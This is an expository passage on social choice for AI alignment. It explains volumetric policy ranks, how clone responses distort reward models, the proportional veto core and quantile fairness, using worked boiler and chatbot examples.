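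When a task has several steps, the averaged policy may need memory. Suppose a developer flips a coin to choose between "always on" and "always off" for the boiler. A single policy can reproduce these runs by flipping a coin in the first hour and repeating that choice from then on. A policy that depends only on the current temperature can't reproduce them, but it can match their average occupancy measure by turning the boiler on with probability 1/3 when the house is cold and always when it is warm. Matching this measure is enough if people care only about expected returns, but it may not be if they compare complete runs.

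In a whole-policy vote, the two options can differ even at a single prompt. In the earlier example of three people with different favourites, we can draw a policy (a, b, c) by choosing a uniformly between 0 and 2/3. We set b to a + 1/3 if a is below 1/3, and to a − 1/3 otherwise. The remaining probability, c, is 1 − a − b. Each of the three probabilities is then equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2/3.

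Now suppose that people compare the drawn policy with a fixed rival (x, y, z). If x is at most 2/3, person 1 prefers the rival with probability 1.5x and the drawn policy with probability 1 − 1.5x. Counting a vote for the drawn policy as +1 and a vote for the rival as −1, person 1's vote averages 1 − 3x. If x is above 2/3, person 1 always votes for the rival, and −1 is still more than 1 − 3x. The same holds for the other two people, so the total is at least

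(1 − 3x) + (1 − 3y) + (1 − 3z) = 3 − 3(x + y + z) = 0.

No rival can beat the drawn policy on average. Against (½, ½, 0), for instance, persons 1 and 2 each prefer the drawn policy a quarter of the time and person 3 always prefers it, so it gets an average of 1.5 votes out of 3. But the average of all the policies in the draw, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), always loses to (½, ½, 0) by 2 to 1.

This happens because of when people vote. Before the draw, each person has an expected return of 1/3, so they would vote on the draw as they would on the averaged policy, and it would lose. The guarantee applies only to votes taken after the draw, averaged over the policies that could have been drawn. Game theorists call this problem the Colonel Blotto game, in which two commanders divide their troops among several battlefields and whoever sends more troops to a battlefield wins it.

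A random draw with this guarantee exists for any finite list of policies. On an infinite set, Sion's theorem doesn't establish whether one exists when people vote on whole policies, because a tiny change in someone's expected return can flip their vote. Even when such a draw exists, people may still dispute the result. Once they know which policy was drawn, two of the three people in this example can always find another that they both prefer.

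## How can one policy be ranked against infinitely many others?

Alamdari and colleagues rank policies by volume because infinitely many policies can't be counted one by one. A policy's volumetric rank for a person is the fraction of the occupancy polytope's volume made up of policies the person likes no better than that one. This is the probability that a policy drawn uniformly at random from the polytope would be no better for them. If a policy ranks at 80%, a random policy has a 20% chance of suiting the person more.

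These ranks depend heavily on what counts as a random policy.

### The equations behind the polytope

A list of frequencies ω(s, a) belongs to some policy exactly when none of them is negative and every state s satisfies

Σₐ ω(s, a) = (1 − γ) p₀(s) + γ Σ Pr(s | s′, a′) ω(s′, a′), where the second sum is over all s′ and a′.

Here p₀(s) is the chance of starting in s, and Pr(s | s′, a′) is the chance of moving to s after action a′ in state s′. Adding up the equations for all states shows that the frequencies sum to 1. If the frequencies are long-run shares of time instead of discounted frequencies, the starting term drops out, γ becomes 1, and a separate equation must make the frequencies sum to 1.

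The boiler from the first section starts cold and has γ = 0.5, so its equations are

ω(cold, on) + ω(cold, off) = 0.5 + 0.5 × [ω(cold, off) + ω(warm, off)]

ω(warm, on) + ω(warm, off) = 0.5 × [ω(cold, on) + ω(warm, on)].

The solutions form the flat triangle between "always on", "thermostat" and "always off", so "volume" here means area.

For a chatbot with fixed prompts, the equations only require that the frequencies of all responses to a prompt add up to the prompt's frequency. Sampling a policy uniformly at random therefore means drawing the response probabilities for each prompt independently, with every possible set of probabilities equally likely.

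### From returns to ranks

The tenant's expected return is 0 at "always off", 1 at "thermostat" and 1.5 at "always on". Take a return v between 0 and 1. The policies that give the tenant v or less form a small triangle at the "always off" corner. It covers a fraction v of the side that leads to "thermostat" and a fraction v/1.5 of the side that leads to "always on", so its share of the total area is the product, v²/1.5. Above 1, it is easier to measure the triangle of better policies at the "always on" corner and subtract it. Together these give

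F(v) = v²/1.5 for v from 0 to 1, and F(v) = 1 − (1.5 − v)²/0.75 for v from 1 to 1.5.

Alamdari and colleagues call this kind of function a person's expected return distribution. It converts a return into a rank.

| Policy | Tenant's return | Tenant's rank | Landlord's return | Landlord's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| always on | 1.5 | 100% | 0 | 0% |
| coin flip when warm | 1.2 | 88% | 0.4 | 12% |
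| thermostat | 1 | 67% | 0.67 | 33% |
| always off | 0 | 0% | 2 | 100% |

Doubling the tenant's rewards or adding a constant to them doesn't change which policies the tenant likes less than the thermostat's policy, so that policy's rank stays at 67%. Ranking is a problem only for people who are indifferent between all policies, and Alamdari and colleagues leave them out.

A rank also differs from a rescaled return. The coin-flip policy gives the tenant 80% of the highest possible return but ranks at 88%, because few policies lie near the "always on" corner.

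The density of returns shows which returns are most common among random policies. For the tenant, the density at v is proportional to the length of the line across the triangle on which the return equals v. The length grows steadily from the "always off" corner, peaks at a return of 1, where the line runs through the "thermostat" corner, and then shrinks to zero. Alamdari and colleagues point out that the density has a single peak for any person and any polytope. This follows from the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, which implies that parallel slices of a convex body cannot shrink and then grow again.

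F is therefore S-shaped, convex up to the peak and concave after it. Extra return raises a person's rank by more and more up to the peak and by less and less beyond it, even though the person's enjoyment of reward stays linear throughout. This shape affects rules that add up ranks, which later sections cover, because the total rises most when extra return goes to people whose returns are near the peak.

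### Estimating a volume

No efficient method is known for computing the exact volume of a polytope with hundreds of dimensions, so Alamdari and colleagues rely on a randomised algorithm that Martin Dyer, Alan Frieze and Ravi Kannan published in 1991. It estimates the volume of a convex body to any desired accuracy, with high probability, and its running time grows only polynomially with the dimension. Running it once on the whole polytope and once on the part below a given return is enough to estimate the rank of a policy with that return.

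A binary search finds the return that corresponds to a given rank. For the tenant's 50% point, the search starts at a return of 0.75, which ranks at 37.5% and is too low, then moves to 1.125, which is too high. Each step halves the remaining interval, and the search converges on 0.87.

Alamdari and colleagues used a simpler method in their warehouse simulation, which had 243 states and 6 actions. They sampled 500,000 random policies, computed everyone's return from each, and fitted a smooth S-shaped curve to each person's returns. Sampling was the most computationally intensive step, taking up to two hours per simulated environment on 20 parallel processes.

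With that many samples, the standard error of a rank near 50% is only about 0.07 percentage points. Ranks near the top are much harder to estimate. If only one in ten million random policies is better for someone than the chosen policy, the sample will probably contain no better policy, and the estimated rank will depend on the shape of the fitted curve.

The ranking also depends on how the random policies are drawn, which Alamdari and colleagues don't specify. One could pick a point uniformly from the polytope, or pick each action probability uniformly. For the boiler, let p be the chance of turning it on when the house is cold and q the chance when it is warm. The tenant does no better than under the thermostat whenever 2p + q ≤ 2. That covers three quarters of all combinations of p and q, so the thermostat ranks at 75% under the second method, instead of 67% under the first. The rank is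 higher because the house is almost never warm when p is small, so q hardly matters and many combinations come close to "always off", which the tenant likes least. For a chatbot with fixed prompts the two methods agree, since each frequency is a response probability multiplied by a constant.

### What happens when an answer appears twice

Suppose there is one state with two actions, a and b. One person gets a reward of 1 for a, and another gets 1 for b. The polytope is a line segment. A policy that chooses a with probability p has a rank of p for the first person and 1 − p for the second, so the 50/50 policy has a rank of 0.5 for both.

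Adding an action b′ that is identical to b in everything but name turns the polytope into a triangle. The policies that choose a with probability p or more form a smaller copy of the triangle, with sides 1 − p times as long, so they take up (1 − p)² of the area. b's supporter likes these policies no better than one that chooses a with probability exactly p, so that policy's rank is (1 − p)² for b's supporter and 1 − (1 − p)² for a's. The 50/50 policy still chooses a with probability ½, but its rank is now 0.75 for a's supporter and 0.25 for b's. The ranks are equal when (1 − p)² = ½, which gives p ≈ 0.29.

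With k versions of b, the exponent 2 becomes k.

| Versions of b | Rank of the 50/50 policy for a's supporter | Rank for b's supporter | Probability of a that equalises ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 7% |

Duplicating b makes random policies choose b more often. The 50/50 policy then ranks higher for a's supporter than for b's, and equalising the ranks shifts some probability from a to b. Anyone who can add actions to the list can therefore shift the result towards the one they like by adding more versions of it.

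The same thing happens whenever two people have exactly opposite preferences. Apart from ties, their ranks add up to 1, so the ranks are equal only at the median of the reference distribution, the distribution of alternatives that the ranks are measured against. The reference distribution alone therefore determines which policy treats both people equally. For the tenant and the landlord, equal ranks give the tenant a return of 0.87 if random policies are drawn uniformly from the polytope, but only 0.75 if their action probabilities are drawn uniformly instead.

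For a language model, the actions are strings of text, and the number of ways to phrase an answer has little to do with its merits. A refusal with a long explanation has far more wordings than a plain "yes". Most possible strings are also meaningless. A policy whose probabilities over all strings were chosen uniformly at random would almost always produce gibberish, so any policy that writes sensible sentences would rank near 100% for every stakeholder.

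### Ten thousand prompts

Ranks have another problem even when each prompt has only two sensible answers. Suppose a person wants a particular answer to each prompt and cares about all the prompts equally. Their return is the probability of getting the answer they want, averaged over the prompts.

With one prompt, the rank equals the return. With two, the rank follows a formula that Alamdari and colleagues give in a proof about a similar case. If v is the sum of the policy's probabilities of giving the wanted answer to each prompt, the rank is v²/2 up to v = 1 and 1 − (2 − v)²/2 after that. A policy that gives the wanted answer 75% of the time on both prompts has v = 1.5 and ranks at 87.5%. Merely splitting one prompt into two equally common phrasings can therefore raise this policy's rank from 75% to 87.5%.

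With many prompts, the returns of random policies cluster near one half. Each probability is uniform between 0 and 1, with mean ½ and variance 1/12, so the average over 10,000 prompts has a standard deviation of √(1/12)/100 ≈ 0.00289. A policy that gives the wanted answer with probability 0.51 is 0.01/0.00289 ≈ 3.46 standard deviations above the mean, so it beats about 99.97% of random policies.

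| Prompts | Rank if the wanted answer has probability 0.51 | Rank if it has probability 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 60% |
| 2 | 52% | 68% |
| 100 | 64% | over 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 99.97% | almost exactly 100% |

With 10,000 prompts, a policy that gives someone 52% of the answers they want ranks about two parts in a trillion below a policy that gives them every answer they want. The ranks still order the two policies correctly, and a rule could use the difference if it were computed with exact arithmetic. But no practical sample could detect the difference, and a rule that adds up ranks would give it almost no weight.

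A policy can also have the same rank for two users but serve them very differently. Suppose one user cares only about a single prompt, while another cares equally about all 10,000. A policy that ranks at 90% for both gives the first user the answer they want 90% of the time, but the second only 50.4% of the time. Volumetric ranks avoid comparing rewards between users, but a rule that equalises or adds up ranks still compares them, and it treats these two outcomes as equally good.

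The difficulty of reaching 50.4% by luck across 10,000 prompts seems the wrong standard, because nobody would propose a policy that chooses its probabilities independently at every prompt. Real alternatives are more consistent. A developer might choose between a mostly blunt chatbot and a mostly gentle one. If each reference policy instead used a single probability of bluntness at every prompt, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, someone who always wants blunt answers would again have a rank equal to their return. However, someone who wants blunt answers to exactly half the prompts would get a return of ½ from every reference policy, so any policy that gave them less than ½ would rank at 0% and any other at 100%.

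### Near-duplicates in reward models

The Borda score has the same weakness, and so do reward models, since they rank responses by Borda score. Halpern and colleagues explain that duplicates are common in practice because the candidate responses usually come from a language model, which produces many versions of a few answers, differing only in wording, order or length. How often each answer appears depends partly on how developers sampled and filtered the responses.

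*Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) gives an example with three responses and three groups of raters, who make up 40%, 30% and 30% of the population. The table below shows how often a random rater prefers the response in each row to the response in each column, with 0.50 for a response compared with itself.

| Response | Against a | Against b | Against c | Total with one c | Total with two copies of c |
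|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.45 | 1.59 | 2.04 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 1.50 | 2.14 |
| c | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.50 | 1.41 | 1.91 |

Response a has the highest score until somebody adds a copy of c. Since b does well against c and a doesn't, the copy makes b the winner, although nobody's opinion has changed.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding copies of an existing option never changes the result. Developers can find and merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to spot. Procaccia and colleagues therefore require robustness to approximate clones. For any tolerance, however small, adding a response that is similar enough to an existing one must not change any learned score by more than that tolerance, and the two similar responses must receive nearly the same score. They assume that raters value similar responses similarly and that the data reflect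 the true share of raters who prefer each response, but standard reward learning fails the requirement even under these assumptions.

Their remedy is to give crowded responses less weight. They represent each response as a point in a space, for example by its embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from the text. The weight of a response is the fraction of the space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. Each comparison counts in proportion to the product of the two responses' weights. The fitted scores then rank responses by how often they win against a random opponent drawn with these weights. In the example, suppose a, b and c each have a weight of ⅓. If the copy of c shares c's weight, the weighted win rates remain 0.53 for a, 0.50 for b and 0.47 for c, so a stays ahead.

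Procaccia and colleagues interpret this as an approximation of what the reward model would learn if the data covered every response in the space. Volumetric rank is similar, but it uses a uniform distribution over policies instead of responses.

Procaccia and colleagues also tested the weights on a single prompt, "Describe Paris". The language model GPT-4o mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of rater, who valued food, art and romance differently. With standard training, descriptions about romance had the highest average reward, but art came first after the researchers added near-duplicates. With the weights, the duplicates barely changed the averages. The researchers acknowledge that the test doesn't show how often duplicates change the ranking in real training data, since the raters were simulated and the duplicates were added deliberately.

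### Who decides what counts as similar?

Similar responses within a cluster can get very different weights. In an example from Procaccia and colleagues, three responses sit at the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1) of a unit square, and the response at (1, 1) has a weight of 0.375. When they add a near-duplicate of it at (0.9, 1), the near-duplicate gets 0.395 and the original drops to 0.025. The pair's combined weight rises only slightly, to 0.42, but the near-duplicate has about 16 times the weight of the original.

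Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) object to this in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*. They want to weight the tasks in a benchmark so that similar tasks don't count several times over. As the new point in the square moves closer to the original, the original's weight falls towards zero, but it jumps back up when the two points coincide and share the weight equally. The weights also depend on an arbitrary choice of where the surrounding space ends.

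For reward models, the uneven split probably does little harm with plenty of data. Raters treat near-duplicates almost alike, so the scores of other responses depend mainly on the pair's combined weight. With little data, the split could be harmful because comparisons involving the original would hardly count.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer instead weight items by drawing a ball of fixed radius around each one and splitting one vote per point equally among the items whose balls contain that point. Near-duplicates have almost the same ball, so they get almost the same weight. If b and b′ are near-duplicates and a is far from both, a gets about half the weight and b and b′ get about a quarter each. Someone must still choose the radius. If it is too small, the balls don't overlap and every item gets the same weight, however similar some of them are.

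Both methods need a measure of distance between responses. Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the choice of measure to the user, and Halpern and colleagues conclude that clone-robust weighting replaces the problem of finding duplicates with the problem of specifying which responses are close. That choice can settle substantive questions, such as whether tone matters. A measure based on factual content treats a blunt and a gentle diagnosis as duplicates, so together they get roughly the weight of one answer, whereas a measure that also reflects tone gives each its own weight. A measure based on shared words would treat "Take both tablets" and "Don't take both tablets" as close, even though no patient would value them similarly.

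The same approach could repair volumetric ranks. If developers merge b and b′ before measuring the polytope, the 50/50 policy again ranks at 0.5 for both people. But merging is safe only if nobody cares about the difference between them. Developers could also change the voting rule to maximal lotteries, which exact copies don't affect. According to Halpern and colleagues, though, adding an approximate clone can change even these lotteries, no matter how close the copy is.

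### Measuring ranks against a base model

Developers could use the base model's outputs as the reference instead of a uniform distribution. A response's rank for a person would then be the chance that they prefer it to a randomly sampled output of the base model. Gibberish would barely affect the ranks, because the base model rarely writes it. The number of ways to word an answer wouldn't affect them either, as long as the base model's total probability for that answer stays the same.

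Ordinary training already comes close to this. Halpern and colleagues show that, if raters compare samples from the base model, training with a KL penalty raises a response's probability by a larger factor when the response has a higher Borda score against the base model's outputs. This holds in the ideal case where training can set each probability freely.

How often the base model gives each response then affects the result. Suppose it gives response c half the time and a and b a quarter each. This has the same effect as adding a copy of c in the earlier example, so b beats a by 0.535 to 0.51. The extra weight on c helps b, which people prefer to c, rather than c itself.

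Ranking whole policies also requires a distribution over policies, whereas a base model is a single policy. Developers could sample one response to every prompt and treat the result as a random deterministic policy, but most policies sampled this way would still score about the same. If the base model gives someone's preferred answer half the time on each of 10,000 prompts, a policy that does so 51% of the time ranks above about 98% of the sampled policies for that person.

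It also favours the status quo. Suppose two people disagree about every prompt, and the base model sides with the first person 70% of the time. A policy then ranks equally for both people only if it also sides with the first person about 70% of the time, since that is the median. A 50/50 policy would rank near 0% for the first person and near 100% for the second. Favouring the status quo may be justified if people would otherwise have to use the base model. But the base model's outputs reflect its training text and often example answers that the developer chose, and neither is a representative sample of users' opinions.

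A mixture of models trained for different groups of people would give alternatives that are more realistic and more consistent across prompts. Developers would have to choose the groups and their weights. No reference distribution is clearly neutral, so it seems sensible to compute the chosen policy under several and check how much it changes.

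## Which fairness guarantees can a chosen policy give every person and group?

A developer can always find a policy that every person likes at least as much as about 37% of all possible policies. There is also always a policy that no group can veto, if each group's veto power matches its share of the population. Sometimes no policy provides both guarantees, because only the second depends on how many people share an opinion.

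### Moulin's proportional veto

The second guarantee is the older one. Moulin (1981), in *The proportional veto principle*, proposed that a group of voters should be able to veto the same share of the candidates as its share of the electorate. *A Note on Rules Achieving Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) gives the exact number. With n voters and m candidates, a group T can veto

⌈m|T|/n⌉ − 1 candidates,

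where |T| is the size of the group and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Because of the −1, all the voters together can veto only m − 1 candidates, which leaves at least one.

A group blocks a candidate c if all its members prefer every candidate in some set B to c, and the group has enough vetoes to rule out every candidate outside B. The proportional veto core is the set of candidates that no group blocks. Moulin proved that this core is never empty.

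*Generalized Veto Core and a Practical Voting Rule with Optimal Metric Distortion* (2023) points out that, with n voters and m alternatives, the veto core never contains an alternative that more than n/m voters rank last. In the first section's election, with 23 voters and three alternatives, that limit is 7.67. Eleven voters rank A last and eight rank B last, so the core contains only C. C also won under Borda, while B won under plurality and A under instant runoff.

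The members of a group must agree on the same set B. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why with an example of two voters. One ranks a first, b second and c third, and the other ranks them in the opposite order. The first voter vetoes c and the second vetoes a. Without the condition, they could also veto b together, because each prefers another candidate to it, and no candidate would be left. Under Moulin's definition, b survives because they don't prefer the same candidate to it.

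### From candidates to volume

Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) extended the proportional veto core to infinitely many alternatives in *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*. Their setting is federated learning, in which many participants train a shared model without pooling their data. Alamdari and colleagues apply the same definition to the occupancy polytope. A group that makes up a share α of the people blocks a policy if some set of policies fills at least 1 − α + ε of the polytope's volume and every member prefers every policy in that set to the blocked one. Here ε is a small margin between 0 and 1/n. For example, a group of 60% can block a policy if its members all prefer a set of policies that fills slightly more than 40% of the volume.

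Chaudhury and colleagues derive three consequences for any policy in the core:

- It ranks at 1/n − ε or higher for every person.
- The policies that would be better for someone and worse for nobody take up less than ε of the volume.
- If a share α of the people have identical preferences, it ranks at about α or higher for all of them. If their ranks for any policy differ by at most δ, the guarantee is still α − 2ε − 3δ.

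With many users, the first guarantee is worth almost nothing, so the third matters most.

In the earlier example, three people each want a different response to one prompt. A policy that gives someone's favourite response with probability p has a rank of 1 − (1 − p)² for that person. Ignoring ε, one person alone blocks a policy if more than two thirds of all policies are better for them, which happens when p is below 18%. Two people block it if more than a third of all policies are better for both of them. Those policies form a triangle whose sides are z times as long as the sides of the triangle of all policies, where z is the probability of the third person's response, so the two people block the policy when z² is above ⅓, or z is above 58%. No other policy can be better for all three people, because the three probabilities always sum to 1.

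The veto core in this example consists of every policy that gives each response a probability between 18% and 58%. It contains (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) but not (½, ½, 0), which person 3 blocks. Under majority rule, every policy loses to another one, and (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) loses to (½, ½, 0).

### Cutting away the worst policies

Chaudhury and colleagues' proof that the core is never empty also provides a way to find a policy in it:

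1. The first person removes the policies they like least, up to a fraction r = 1/n − ε/(n + 1) of the polytope's volume.
2. Each of the others in turn removes the policies they like least from what remains, also up to r of the original volume.
3. The algorithm returns the remaining policy with the highest total return.

Since returns are linear, each removal is a single flat cut that keeps every policy giving the person a return of at least v. A binary search finds v by estimating volumes. The estimates need some care, because a cut that is slightly too large could leave nothing for the next person.

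With exact volumes, some policies always remain, because the n cuts remove only n × r = 1 − nε/(n + 1) of the volume.

To see that no group blocks a remaining policy x, suppose that a group T does. Its members all prefer the policies in some set B to x, and B takes up at least 1 − |T|/n + ε of the volume. No member removed anything in B, because each person removes their worst policies first and would have removed x before any policy in B. All the members' cuts therefore lie outside B, which leaves a volume of at most |T|/n − ε. But the cuts don't overlap, so together they take up |T| × r = |T|/n − ε|T|/(n + 1). This is more than the available volume because |T| is smaller than n + 1, so no such group exists.

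The last step makes the result Pareto optimal. Suppose another policy were better for someone and worse for nobody. It would give everyone at least the return their cut requires, so it would be among the remaining policies. Its total return would be higher, which contradicts the choice in step 3.

Adding up people's returns, even after rescaling them, means comparing one person's rewards with another's, but this does limited harm because the cuts have already ruled out most policies.

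The order of the cuts can matter much more. In the three-person example, a very small ε leaves almost no choice in the last step, and the result is approximately as follows.

| Person | Probability of their favourite response | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| cuts first | 18% | 33% |
| cuts second | 24% | 42% |
| cuts last | 58% | 82% |

Everyone removes the same volume, but this moves the limit further when less of the triangle remains. The result is in the core, although it treats three people in identical positions very differently.

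For finite elections, *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) proposes a rule that treats all voters alike. *Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) describes a version in which all voters wear down their least-liked remaining candidate at the same speed. When a candidate is used up, the voters who were wearing it down move on to their least-liked candidate among those left. If everyone cut into the triangle at the same time in this way, symmetry would lead to (⅓, ⅓, ⅓). A simpler remedy is to draw the order by lot, but this equalises only people's chances.

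### A minimum rank for every person

Quantile fairness is easier to state. A policy is q-quantile fair if its volumetric rank is at least q for every person.

The idea comes from *Fair Division via Quantile Shares* (2023), which studies how to share items that can't be split. A person's rank for an allocation is the fraction of all possible allocations that they like no more than that one. According to Alamdari and colleagues, everyone can always get a rank of at least 1/(2e), or about 18%, if the Erdős Matching Conjecture holds, which is an unproved statement in combinatorics. Without the conjecture, the known guarantee is only about 5%, and it requires that people value a bundle at the sum of its items' values.

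Policies allow a guarantee twice as high, with no conjecture, because people can compromise on probabilities. The proof uses the centroid of the polytope, which is the average of all its points. The mathematician Branko Grünbaum proved in 1960 that any flat cut through the centroid of a d-dimensional convex body leaves at least

(d/(d + 1))ᵈ

of the volume on each side. This is ½ in one dimension and 4/9 in two, and it falls towards 1/e, or about 36.8%, as d grows. The extreme case is a cone. Its centroid lies d/(d + 1) of the way from the tip to the base, so a cut parallel to the base leaves a copy of the cone at the tip that is smaller by this factor in all d dimensions.

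The fairness guarantee follows in three steps:

1. Take the policy at the centroid and any person.
2. Their return is linear, so the policies that give them exactly the centroid's return form a flat cut through it.
3. The policies on the worse side take up at least 1/e of the volume, so the centroid ranks at 1/e or higher for this person.

The argument doesn't depend on how many people there are or what they want, so a single policy meets the guarantee for everyone. In the boiler example, d is 2 and the guarantee is 44%. The centroid gives the tenant a return of 0.83 and ranks at 46% for the tenant and 54% for the landlord.

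Alamdari and colleagues state the bound with |S| × |A| − 1 in place of d, which gives a slightly lower figure when there are several states. They also correctly claim that no higher guarantee is possible for one state, though showing this takes the right example. Suppose one prompt has ℓ possible responses, and each of ℓ people dislikes a different response and is indifferent among the others. Any policy gives some response a probability p of at least 1/ℓ. For the person who dislikes that response, the policies that are no better are those that give it a probability of p or more. These policies form a smaller copy of the polytope, with (1 − p)^(ℓ−1) of its volume. That fraction is at most (1 − 1/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which equals Grünbaum's bound for d = ℓ − 1.

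In the example Alamdari and colleagues give in both the preprint and the conference version, each person instead likes one response, and the limit is different. They calculate the volume of the policies that are better for a person, whereas their definition of quantile fairness uses the volume of those that are no better.

| Responses and people | Highest rank for everyone if each dislikes one response | If each likes one response |
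|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 44% | 56% |
| 10 | 39% | 61% |
| very many | 37% | 63% |

The slip doesn't affect the theorem, since the version with disliked responses proves the claim.

### Finding the highest guarantee

The centroid is a poor choice in practice because it takes no account of what anyone wants. For a chatbot with fixed prompts, it gives every possible response to a prompt the same probability. Alamdari and colleagues point out that another policy might rank at 99% for everybody, so they look for the highest rank that a policy can give to all people at once:

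1. Choose a target rank q.
2. For each person, find the return that ranks at q.
3. Check whether any point in the polytope gives everyone at least that return.
4. If so, raise q, and otherwise lower it. Repeat until the remaining interval is small enough.
5. Among the policies that reach the final q, choose the one with the highest total return.

Step 3 is a linear program, a problem with only linear equations and inequalities, so computers can solve it efficiently. Ten rounds are enough to find q to within a tenth of a percentage point. Step 2 is the hard part because it requires estimating volumes.

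In the example where three people each like a different response, a target of 50% requires each response to have a probability of at least 29%. These minimums add up to 88%, so such a policy exists. A target of 75% requires at least 50% for each response, which is impossible. The search converges on a target of 56%, where each response has a probability of one third.

### When the two guarantees conflict

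Suppose that 99 people want a blunt answer to a prompt and one person wants a gentle one. If the policy is blunt with probability p, its rank is p for the 99 and 1 − p for the other person. The highest rank that everyone can have at once is 50%, so the algorithm above gives each answer half the time. The veto core requires a rank of 99% for the majority and 1% for the minority, so p must be 99%.

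No policy here is both in the core and 1/e-quantile fair, because that would require p to be at most 63%. The core seems the better guide here, since a coin flip gives one person as much influence as 99 others. Chaudhury and colleagues make a similar point about federated learning, where a rule that favors the worst-off participant lets one participant with unusual data make the model worse for everyone else. But if the answer could seriously harm the one person, a 1% guarantee gives them little protection, and neither method accounts for the size of the harm.

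The core's proportionality also depends on the reference distribution. Suppose the same 100 people disagree in the same way about 10,000 equally important prompts. Because of the clustering described in the previous section, the majority reaches a rank of 99% with only 50.7% of the answers it wants, so the core barely distinguishes a group of 99 from a group of one. With the previous section's alternative, in which each reference policy is equally blunt at every prompt, the majority gets 99% of the answers it wants. Chaudhury and colleagues note that their definition works with measures other than volume.

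### Five voters and two people with different stakes

Both guarantees rule out AAA, the policy that won the separate elections in the example with five people and three prompts. A policy there consists of the probability of answering A to each prompt, so the polytope is a cube. AAA gives persons 1, 2 and 3 one wanted answer each. For each of them, the policies no better than AAA fill one corner of the cube, with a sixth of its volume. These corners don't overlap, so all three people prefer every policy in the remaining half to AAA. Three fifths of the voters can block a policy if they all prefer a little over 40% of the cube's volume to it, so these three block AAA.

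| Policy | Rank for persons 1 to 3 | Rank for persons 4 and 5 | Total wanted answers | In the core? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAA | 17% | 100% | 9 | no |
| A with probability 90% at each prompt | 22% | over 99% | 8.7 | yes |
| coin flip at each prompt | 50% | 50% | 7.5 | yes |
| BBB | 83% | 0% | 6 | no |

BBB beat AAA in a whole-policy vote, but either person 4 or person 5 alone can block BBB, because almost every other policy is better for them.

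No person or group can block the coin flips. To do so, one person would have to prefer over 80% of the volume to the coin flips, and two people would have to agree on over 60%, but each person prefers only half. Three people would have to agree on over 40%, but any three include two with different favourites, who agree on only 21%. Four people would have to agree on over 20%, but any four include three with different favourites, who agree on only 6%. All five together can't block the coin flips either, because no policy is better for all of them.

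The coin flips also give the highest possible rank for everyone. Persons 1, 2, 3 and 4 always get six wanted answers between them, or 1.5 each on average, so one of them can get more only if another gets less. However, the coin flips reduce total agreement from 9 to 7.5.

Most of that loss comes from making the ranks equal. The core also contains the policy that answers A with probability 90%, which keeps the total at 8.7. Persons 1 to 3 jointly prefer 0.9³/2 = 36% of the volume to it, just short of what they need to block it. No deterministic policy is in the core. Under four of the eight, someone gets no wanted answers and blocks the policy. Each of the other four is somebody's favourite but gives everyone with a different favourite only one wanted answer, and those people block it just as persons 1 to 3 block AAA.

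When people care about different prompts, fairness requires no sacrifice. In the earlier two-person example, both get a return of 0.9 if each decides the prompt they care about. Another policy is better for person 1 only if its loss on the important prompt is less than a ninth of its gain on the other. These better policies form a triangle with sides of 1/9 and 1 inside a unit square, or 1/18 of the area. The chosen policy's rank is therefore 17/18, or 94%, for person 1, and the same for person 2.

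No policy gives both people a higher rank, because their returns never add up to more than 1.8. Separate elections produce two coin flips, which would rank at 50% for both people. The coin flips are also outside the core for a small ε, because both people prefer 22% of the policy volume to them, and when everyone agrees, a share of only ε is enough to rule a policy out.

### Larger policy spaces and other weights

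Grünbaum's inequality requires a convex set of policies. A language model with shared parameters may not be able to represent every mixture of its policies, so the guarantee can be much lower. For example, if a model can give only one fixed response to a prompt and each of n people dislikes a different one of n responses, every available policy is the worst option for one person and ranks at only 1/n for them. Chaudhury and colleagues prove that the veto core exists even without convexity, for almost any set of models and any reasonable preferences, including those that arise with neural networks.

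Finding such a model is harder, because nobody can measure volumes in the space of all neural networks. Chaudhury and colleagues therefore train one model, generate variants that suit each participant better, and let participants take turns removing the variants they like least. In one test with 100 participants, whose images were rotated by different angles, the chosen model ranked at 85% or higher for everybody, compared with 79% to 81% for three other methods. Total performance was about the same. But these ranks cover only the variants their method generated and the three competing models, so they don't show how the chosen model compares with all possible models.

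Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, study the core for written statements drawn from any reference distribution. They prove that a random alternative is in the core with probability at least ε, and that sampling alternatives and voters is enough to find one. They also show that the core can be empty without the margin ε. Suppose the alternatives are the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, number i has probability 1/2ⁱ, and everybody prefers larger numbers. Everyone would veto any number in favour of the next. This can't happen in an occupancy polytope with linear returns. The polytope includes its boundary, and the volume that a group prefers changes continuously with the policy, so some policy remains in the core as ε shrinks to zero.

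Other extensions change how much weight a group needs to veto candidates. *Generalized Veto Core* assigns weights to voters and candidates, and a group must have more weight than the candidates it wants to veto. *Regularizing the Veto Core* (2026) discusses a family of rules in which a candidate's weight depends on how many voters rank it among their top k. With k = 1, only first places count, which favours large groups. When k equals the number of candidates, all candidates have equal weight and the rule gives Moulin's core, which protects minorities more. In the election with 23 voters, B has nine first places, so with k = 1 the eight voters who rank it last can no longer block it. For policies, changing the candidates' weights amounts to changing the reference distribution.

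A developer who offers several models could use the version of the core for committees in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences* (2026), which also limits how many of the candidates a group opposes can win together. Micha and Kizilkaya extend the core to complete rankings, where a group's objection limits how high a candidate can be placed. This protection weakens further down the ranking because every candidate must appear somewhere.

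## How do plurality, approval and Borda work over policies, and how do the rules compare?

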